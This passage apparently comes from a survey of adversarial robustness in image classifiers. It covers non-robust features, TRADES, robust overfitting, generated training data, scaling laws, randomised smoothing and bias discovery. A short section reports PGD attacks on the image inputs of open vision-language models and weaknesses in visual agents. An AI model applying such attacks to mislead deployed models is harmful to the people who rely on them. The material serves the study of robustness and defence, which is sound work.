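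They used the same measure to re-examine the images rebuilt from a robust network. When they repeated that experiment, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. If so, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, but fewer than 10% of them scored below 0.10 on the measure at 8/255, so non-robust features had evidently come back.

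Crawford and colleagues explain this with 2021 evidence from Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon that robust and non-robust features are entangled and that a network can build a robust feature out of many non-robust ones. An image that shows the robust feature then also contains its non-robust parts, which ordinary training can use separately. This weakens the idea that researchers can cleanly separate a dataset's robust features from its non-robust ones. It doesn't undermine the fixed-target result, because that experiment doesn't depend on a clean separation.

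### Non-robust features in medical images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five public medical datasets, including X-rays, retinal scans and microscope images of tissue, all reduced to 32×32 pixels. They attacked each training image with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, relabelled it as the target class, and trained a new network on the results. They also trained networks adversarially to measure how well robust features work alone. They report accuracy with every class weighted equally.

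The network trained on relabelled images scored well above chance on all five datasets. It reached 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images altered by blur, noise, compression and changes of contrast, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the standard ones on every dataset except the pneumonia one.

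| Dataset | Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | Unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

This changes the trade-off for a hospital, because non-robust features help only while new images resemble the training images. Mouton and colleagues caution that the corruptions are artificial and that training on similar corruptions might narrow the gap. Their claim that the relabelled networks must rely on non-robust features alone is too strong, because they used random targets, the version in which Goh found leakage, and did not report results for fixed targets.

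### High-dimensional geometry as a rival explanation

Other researchers argue that the number of dimensions alone could make adversarial examples unavoidable, whatever features a network learns. They rely on concentration of measure, the mathematical fact that in many high-dimensional distributions, any region with more than a tiny share of the probability lies close to almost every point.

Suppose that images were lists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a classifier mislabelled 1% of them. At least half of all images would then lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58 of a mislabelled image, however the errors were arranged. That distance is small compared with the 19.6 that typically separates two random images, and it is close to the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5. No training method could prevent this without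 lowering the 1% error rate.

The result assumes that the values vary independently. Real photographs vary mostly in a few directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. If the same total variation lay in only 20 directions, the standard deviation in each would be 3.1, and the guaranteed distance would grow to 7.2. That is far outside any usual budget, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer cover small perturbations.

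Ilyas and colleagues accept that a barrier of this kind may exist for natural images, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks. Human vision is the other standard counterexample. A true barrier would apply to any classifier that makes errors, including people, yet people do not notice the changes that fool a network. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement and search for the worst perturbation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* claims only that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, people gain robustness by giving up some accuracy.

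### How much of image space does a class fill?

*Exponential misalignment*, a preprint of March 2026, offers a newer geometric argument, which concerns the regions that a network assigns to each class instead of the distribution of the images. It defines a class region as the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class with over 90% confidence. To sample the region, the paper starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. It then estimates the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. The main estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ along the principal directions of the samples:

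(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The ratio is k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It is about 10 for the natural photographs in a CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for a standard network's class regions. On ImageNet, it is roughly 20 for photographs and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the class regions of a standard ResNet-50. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has regions just as large, even for a caption of random letters.

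The proposed explanation is that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. In a simplified model that treats class regions as ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum. The lower figure corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual limit on perturbation size, so the simplified model reproduces the trend but not the tiny perturbations.

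*Exponential misalignment* then tests two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and those regions lay further from random noise. Even in the most robust network, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the lowest-dimensional regions (horse, dog and deer) looked recognisably like the animals, while samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise.

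These are correlations, and adversarial training could produce them directly, since it pushes each class region away from images of other classes. The two predictions are also less independent than they seem. In a standard network, a small step along the gradient from the starting noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples are still mostly noise. Noise varies in every direction, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. The size of a class region also does not explain why a network can learn to recognise real frogs from perturbed images of dogs, and any purely geometric account would need something more to explain this.

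## More data, more compute and proofs of robustness, 2018–2026

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on nearly all its training images but only half of the test images. Much of the progress since then has come from narrowing that gap, mainly with more training images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to about 75%, but most of that increase came before 2024.

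### Why robustness can need more images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the number of training examples needed for a robust classifier with the number needed for one that is only accurate. They studied an artificial problem with two classes, in which each input has d values drawn from normal distributions with mean θ in one class and −θ in the other. The standard deviation σ is large, proportional to the fourth root of d, so no single value reveals much about the class.

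A single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A linear classifier can use one training example as its list of weights. A new input then scores about 10,000 in favour of its true class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

These weights are mostly noise, however. Their average absolute size is about 4.07, although the true means have a size of only 1. An attacker who moves every value by 0.25 against its weight lowers the score by

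0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000 ≈ 10,200

which cuts accuracy to about half. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier withstands it on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness in this problem, and that no learning algorithm can achieve it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. If each input had 100 times as many values, a robust classifier would therefore need roughly ten times as many examples, while a single example would still be enough for one that only had to be accurate.

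The gap depends on the data. In a second artificial problem, every value is either 1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each value needs no extra examples to become robust. MNIST resembles this problem, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer images than robust accuracy did. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), later work on similar artificial problems found that robust learning always needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning.

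### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train a network for as long as they can, because longer training rarely lowers its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it substantially lowers accuracy on attacked test images. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when they first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

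| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues chose that point using the test images rather than separate validation images, so their best figures are slightly optimistic. They also tried penalties on the weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better on its own than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images could improve on it, though the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. The improvement from extra images fits the view that adversarial training was short of data.

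### The TRADES objective

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's robust error into two parts. The first is its ordinary error on clean images. The second, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

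minimise over f: E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here x′ ranges over all images within the budget around x. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second term measures how far the network's output can move when an attacker alters the image, whether or not the original output was correct. Mądry's objective instead compares the output on the altered image with the true label and has no separate term for the clean image.

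For each training image, TRADES proceeds as follows:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the image. The second term is at its minimum at the image itself, so its gradient there is zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.
2. Take PGD steps that push the output away from the output on the clean image.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two terms.

The weight 1/λ, which later papers call β, controls how heavily TRADES penalizes unstable predictions. TRADES becomes ordinary training when the weight is close to zero. If the weight is very large, the best solution is to give every image the same label, which is stable but useless. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

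| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as the weight grows. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.

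With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's network under the same attack. It also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. But when Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to plain PGD training, it reached 56.8%, matching TRADES. TRADES had also depended on early stopping. In their rerun, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when training continued to the end. Much of the new objective's apparent advantage therefore came from early stopping.

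TRADES also needs careful testing because, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work showed that some of its settings cause gradient masking. The method has still become a standard part of robust training, partly because its second term does not use the label.

### Unlabelled photographs

Checking whether a network's output is stable does not require labelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* to enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images and used it to guess labels for 500,000 similar pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They then ran TRADES on both sets together.

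Robust accuracy was 62.5% against the strongest attack in the paper's tests, a version of PGD, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy to 59.5%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only when the training objective includes it.

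In an experiment on SVHN, Carmon and colleagues found that the labels on extra training images mattered little. They replaced the labels on the dataset's 531,000 extra images with a classifier's guesses. Training on these images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more. They also showed theoretically that the additional examples needed for robustness in Schmidt's artificial problem can all be unlabelled.

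Suitable photographs soon ran out. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but going to a million brought no further gain. Photographs were added in order of how well they matched the CIFAR-10 classes, so a larger set contained more that belonged to none of them.

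### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models removed this limit. They learn to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps, and they can produce any number of new images of a given class. In a copy of the RobustBench table that Nicholas Carlini posted, the two leading CIFAR-10 networks, both from 2023, had trained with 50 million generated images. The one by Wang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, and the one by Peng and colleagues had 71.07%. Both are more than 11 points above the 59.5% of Carmon's network, although some of the difference comes from larger networks and other changes in training.

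Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of the generated images by training the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and generated images from a pool of 50 million. They tested each trained version with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
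| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by almost 17 points and clean accuracy by 17. The network was a vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so other designs would probably gain less. Trained on generated images alone, the network did almost as well as with the best mixture of real and generated images.

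### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

If more images and larger networks both help, a natural question is how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images, including this one:

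L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The fit showed that Wang's network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher than Wang's. Their largest network, trained on 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

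The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors of 2024. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the fitted curve to almost a billion times as much compute. It also assumes that training methods do not improve. Relying on scale alone does seem impractical, but the exact limit is much less certain.

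### Attacked images that people mislabel too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error came from altered images that people would also mislabel. Their best network misclassified 2,629 test images altered by AutoAttack, including those it had already got wrong before alteration. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all of the altered images. The three people then labelled the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images.

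The team classed an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. Some had no recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle.

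This conflicts with the assumption behind the usual budget, that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. In 32×32-pixel images, an attack on a robust network sometimes alters it. Leaving out these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the images people can recognise.

If people correctly labeled all the images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the ceiling from the scaling law. The match may be a coincidence, because the images came from attacks on one particular network, and attacks on a more robust one might produce more or fewer invalid images. Three colleagues are also a very small sample, as the paper acknowledges.

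### One-step training and its collapse

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each attack takes many steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, it typically requires more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A one-step attack would reduce that to about twice as much.

Mądry's group had found that networks trained with plain FGSM failed completely under PGD. In 2020, Wong and colleagues revived FGSM training by starting the single step from a random point within the budget, and their networks withstood PGD fairly well. But after training has gone well for many passes through the data, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop almost to zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

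This happens because a single full step nearly always moves pixel values to the edge of the budget. If the budget is 8 grey levels, the network can learn to give the right answer at a distance of 8 in the direction of the attack while still giving a wrong one at a distance of 4. The one-step attack doesn't test the smaller distance, so the training loss is very low and training doesn't correct the error. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the error immediately.

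Rice and colleagues distinguish this collapse from robust overfitting, which also affects one-step training. In robust overfitting, the network still resists attacks on its training images but gradually gets worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it also loses its resistance to PGD on the training images. The collapse is therefore easy to detect by running a short PGD attack on a few training images at regular intervals, and the training program can return to earlier weights if accuracy suddenly falls.

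### The best scores in 2026

The table compares CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. MeanSparse, in the last row, is a step added after training that suppresses small deviations of a network's features from their average.

| Network | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
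| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Network and dataset sized by scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Large vision transformer, five times as many training passes | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | MeanSparse on the network design that Bartoldson's group used | 93.6% | 75.3% |

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, names the MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first, probably because it uses an older copy of the leaderboard. MeanSparse and the vision transformer differ by about 30 of 10,000 test images, too few to show which is more robust. The transformer makes a third fewer errors on clean images, which probably matters more in practice.

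One of the strongest networks on ImageNet is a Swin-L, another transformer design. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that it has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Both figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

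Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary networks on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* average 93.7% accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 74.9% and 96.1%, and on ImageNet 77.9% and 91.0%. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When *VanillaBench* compares all its robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same or the closest available design, the average gap is 8.5 percentage points.

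A network with high robust accuracy does not necessarily categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, but the average had to be about 50% because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks could match each choice. A fairer test used 17 robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

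### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An attacker can run PGD on the image, as with a classifier, using the loss on the correct answer. Few of these models have been adversarially trained, so there is little reason to expect them to resist the attack.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion weights and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They ran untargeted PGD on the images in a set of visual questions, which made both models less accurate. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations, so higher accuracy on unaltered images does not imply greater robustness.

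*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that CLIP, whose image encoder many vision-language models use, is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Auto-ART* cites work that found systematic weaknesses in agents that act on visual input, including in how they use tools.

The open vision-language models in these tests are still easy to fool with small perturbations. The tests don't measure how easily the leading closed models of late 2026 can be fooled. Outsiders can try only black-box attacks on those models, so a failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness.

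### Proof by randomised smoothing

The robust accuracies above are all upper bounds, whereas randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that decides by vote:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. Carmon and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with the 2019 proof that g resists small ℓ2 perturbations if f copes well with the noise. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the leading class, A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up, B. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

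R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the proof uses this overlap to bound how much the votes can change. In the worst case, the share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the share of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). R is the distance at which these two shares become equal.

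For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the calculation is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

At that distance, the worst case is a tie at 50% each. If the leading class is correct, the image is safe from every attack within the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Carmon and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the leading class and another 10,000 to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong for each image. It also applies only to the voting classifier g, which must run f thousands of times to certify one image.

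Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the confidence bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. A larger σ extends the guarantee but hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes. To improve f, Carmon and colleagues trained it with a version of TRADES that replaces the worst-case perturbation with random noise. Adding their 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified ℓ2 accuracy by 5 points.

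### Proved and measured robustness compared

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it.

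That 71% applies to a much smaller budget than the Swin-L network's 62.3% under AutoAttack. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1 on a 224×224 photograph, twelve times the certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker changes every pixel value equally, a length of 0.5 amounts to a third of a grey level per value.

The ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is just as hard to certify this way. A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so certifying against it with 10,000 noisy copies requires a σ of at least 0.54, even if the vote is unanimous. That is more than half the range from black to white, and few 32×32 images remain recognisable under that much noise.

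Attack results and certificates are easier to compare at small ℓ2 budgets. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues correctly classifies 97.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 86.1% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. AutoAttack's four strong attacks failed on that 86.1%, whereas a smoothing certificate rules out all attacks within its radius.

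## Finding a classifier's global biases with robust models and perturbations, 2017–2026

Attacks and certificates measure how stable a classifier's label is around each image, but they do not show what the classifier relies on across images, such as water when it labels ducks. Since 2017, several groups have adapted adversarially trained networks and perturbations to look for these dependencies.

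### Two kinds of bug

An adversarial example is an error at one input, whereas a global bias is a systematic dependence of a classifier's predictions on some feature, class or subgroup, and it shows only across many images. If nearly all the ducks in a dataset are swimming, a classifier that relies on water can label every one of them correctly, and nobody will notice the bias until the classifier is tested on photos of ducks on grass.

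Inspecting errors one at a time is a slow way to find a global bias. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) cites a commercial system for reading emotions from faces that systematically failed on young children, a pattern that one misread face would not have revealed.

Non-robust features are also easy to confuse with spurious features. A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse its link to the label, and spurious if it occurs with a class without being part of the object. A feature can be either, both or neither, as these examples for a water bird show (the two in the bottom row are hypothetical).

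| | Part of the bird | Not part of the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Survives small perturbations | The shape of its head | The water behind it |
| A small perturbation can reverse it | A plumage texture too faint to notice | Faint sensor noise from a camera that took most of the water-bird pictures |

The water cue matters most for debugging. A network can rely on a lake and still pass a test of robust accuracy, because changing every pixel value by 4 grey levels cannot turn the lake into a meadow. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues concern the bottom row of the table and do not distinguish between its two cells.

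Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) give the example of flowers, which are part of the object for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features they found in ImageNet, 63.8% were genuine features of some other class.

### One perturbation for most images

An attack normally computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed perturbation can change a network's label on most photographs. They look for a perturbation v that meets two conditions:

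‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to a photograph x, ξ is the size limit, and 1 − δ is the share of labels that v should change. The algorithm builds v up gradually:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images. The main experiments used 10,000, or about ten per ImageNet class.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its label, move on.
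3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes x + v to the decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, project it back to the nearest perturbation within the limit.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the required share of labels.

The table gives the fooling rate, the share of labels that changed, on 50,000 validation images that were not used to compute v. The ℓ∞ limit was 10 grey levels, two and a half times the usual limit for ImageNet. The ℓ2 limit was 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale and 4% of the ℓ2 norm of an average image.

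| Network | ℓ∞ up to 10 | ℓ2 up to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The network had already mislabelled some of these images, so a changed label is not always a new error. Still, the rates are far above the 10% that random perturbations of the same ℓ2 length achieved on CaffeNet. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The perturbations also transferred between networks, with fooling rates from 39% to 74%.

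Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to similarities between distant parts of the decision boundary. For each image they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation, which points toward the nearest part of the boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. If they were unrelated from image to image, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one, roughly 20,000. A random perturbation of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels on new images.

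Local failures at different images therefore have a common cause, and in that sense the weakness is global, but it is harder to call it a bias. The pattern in v does not occur in ordinary photographs, and a person looking at it cannot name what the network has mistaken for an object. The closest thing to a bias is that the network assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

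Training on the perturbations helped only a little. Five more passes through the data, with universal perturbations added to about half of the images, lowered the fooling rate on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%.

### Using an attack to sort photographs

Researchers can use an attack to learn about unaltered photographs by recording which ones resist it. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran an iterated version of FGSM on the images of a class. They treated images that kept their correct label after ten steps as prototypes, typical of what the network had learned about the class. Images that lost their label after one step were "criticisms", which fit the learned class badly.

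They then inspected a selection of prototypes and criticisms from the class "basketball" for a ResNet-101.

| Images labelled "basketball" | With at least one black person | With at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The training images for the basketball class were balanced by skin colour, but black people were overrepresented in the images on which the network's label was most stable. To check whether skin colour affected the label, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled all the pictures with a black person as basketball and gave the others different labels. Stock and Cisse suggest that black people may be more common in this class than in the rest of ImageNet, but did not test this.

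The pairs are good evidence that the bias exists, though a handful of chosen pictures cannot show how large it is. The evidence that attacks choose better examples than other methods is weaker. In one study, online workers had to assign an image to one of six classes after seeing six examples of each. They succeeded 57.1% of the time with prototypes and criticisms chosen by the attack, 50.6% with those chosen by an established statistical method, and 49.8% with random examples. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points, so chance could explain the difference.

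This approach needs no robust model because the attack runs on the network the engineer wants to debug. However, a person still has to look at the sorted photographs and guess what they have in common.

### Why robust models are easier to read

Researchers can make that guess easier by visualising a network's features. They compute the gradient of one feature's value with respect to the image and change the image in that direction, which strengthens whatever the feature responds to. The result usually looks like noise for a standard network, but people can often recognise an object or a texture when the network was adversarially trained.

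The likely reason is that the standard network uses non-robust features. In the earlier example of brightness and a faint pattern, the pattern's weight is 125 times as large as the weight on brightness, so a gradient step changes the pattern 125 times as much. Adversarial training penalises this sensitivity, so raising a feature's value takes a larger change to the image, which people can see.

Most of the methods below use the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet-50, which consists of 2,048 numbers. The score for class k is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

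score_k(x) = Σⱼ w_kj φⱼ(x) + b_k

A feature φⱼ with a high value and a large weight w_kj contributes a lot to the prediction. Singla and colleagues illustrate each feature with the images that give it the highest values, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and a "feature attack", an image altered by gradient steps to amplify the feature. For one feature, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third, which left it unclear what the feature detected. The feature attack amplified limbs and tails, showing that the feature detected those.

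They showed 1,200 of these visualisations to 312 online workers, who gave 5,971 answers. By their own ratings, the workers described more than 800 of the visualisations easily and confidently. When asked which view helped most, they named the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18% and both in 32%. This shows that people found the features easy to describe, but not whether they described them correctly.

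### Clusters of failures

Singla and colleagues built these features into a debugging method called Barlow. The robust network supplies the features, but the network under inspection can be a different one. For each class, Barlow works as follows:

1. Collect the images that carry the class label, to study missed objects, or the images that the network assigns to the class, to study false alarms.
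2. Record the robust features of each image and whether the inspected network got it wrong.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about the errors.
4. Fit a small decision tree that splits the images by feature values, so that errors concentrate in some of the branches.
5. Visualise the feature behind the most important split, and let a person decide what it means.

Barlow ranks the resulting clusters by multiplying each cluster's error rate by its share of all the errors in the class. This favours clusters that have a high error rate and account for many of the class's errors.

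A standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.9% of the ImageNet training images of purses. One feature, which looked like a buckle in the visualisations, split the images into two clusters. The cluster where the feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of all the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% in the other cluster, roughly half as high.

A buckle is part of a purse, so Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasised feature, not a spurious one. Other splits exposed spurious features. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" for a dog without a collar, it was wrong 31.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% for that prediction overall. For monasteries without greenery, the error rate was 25 percentage points above the class average.

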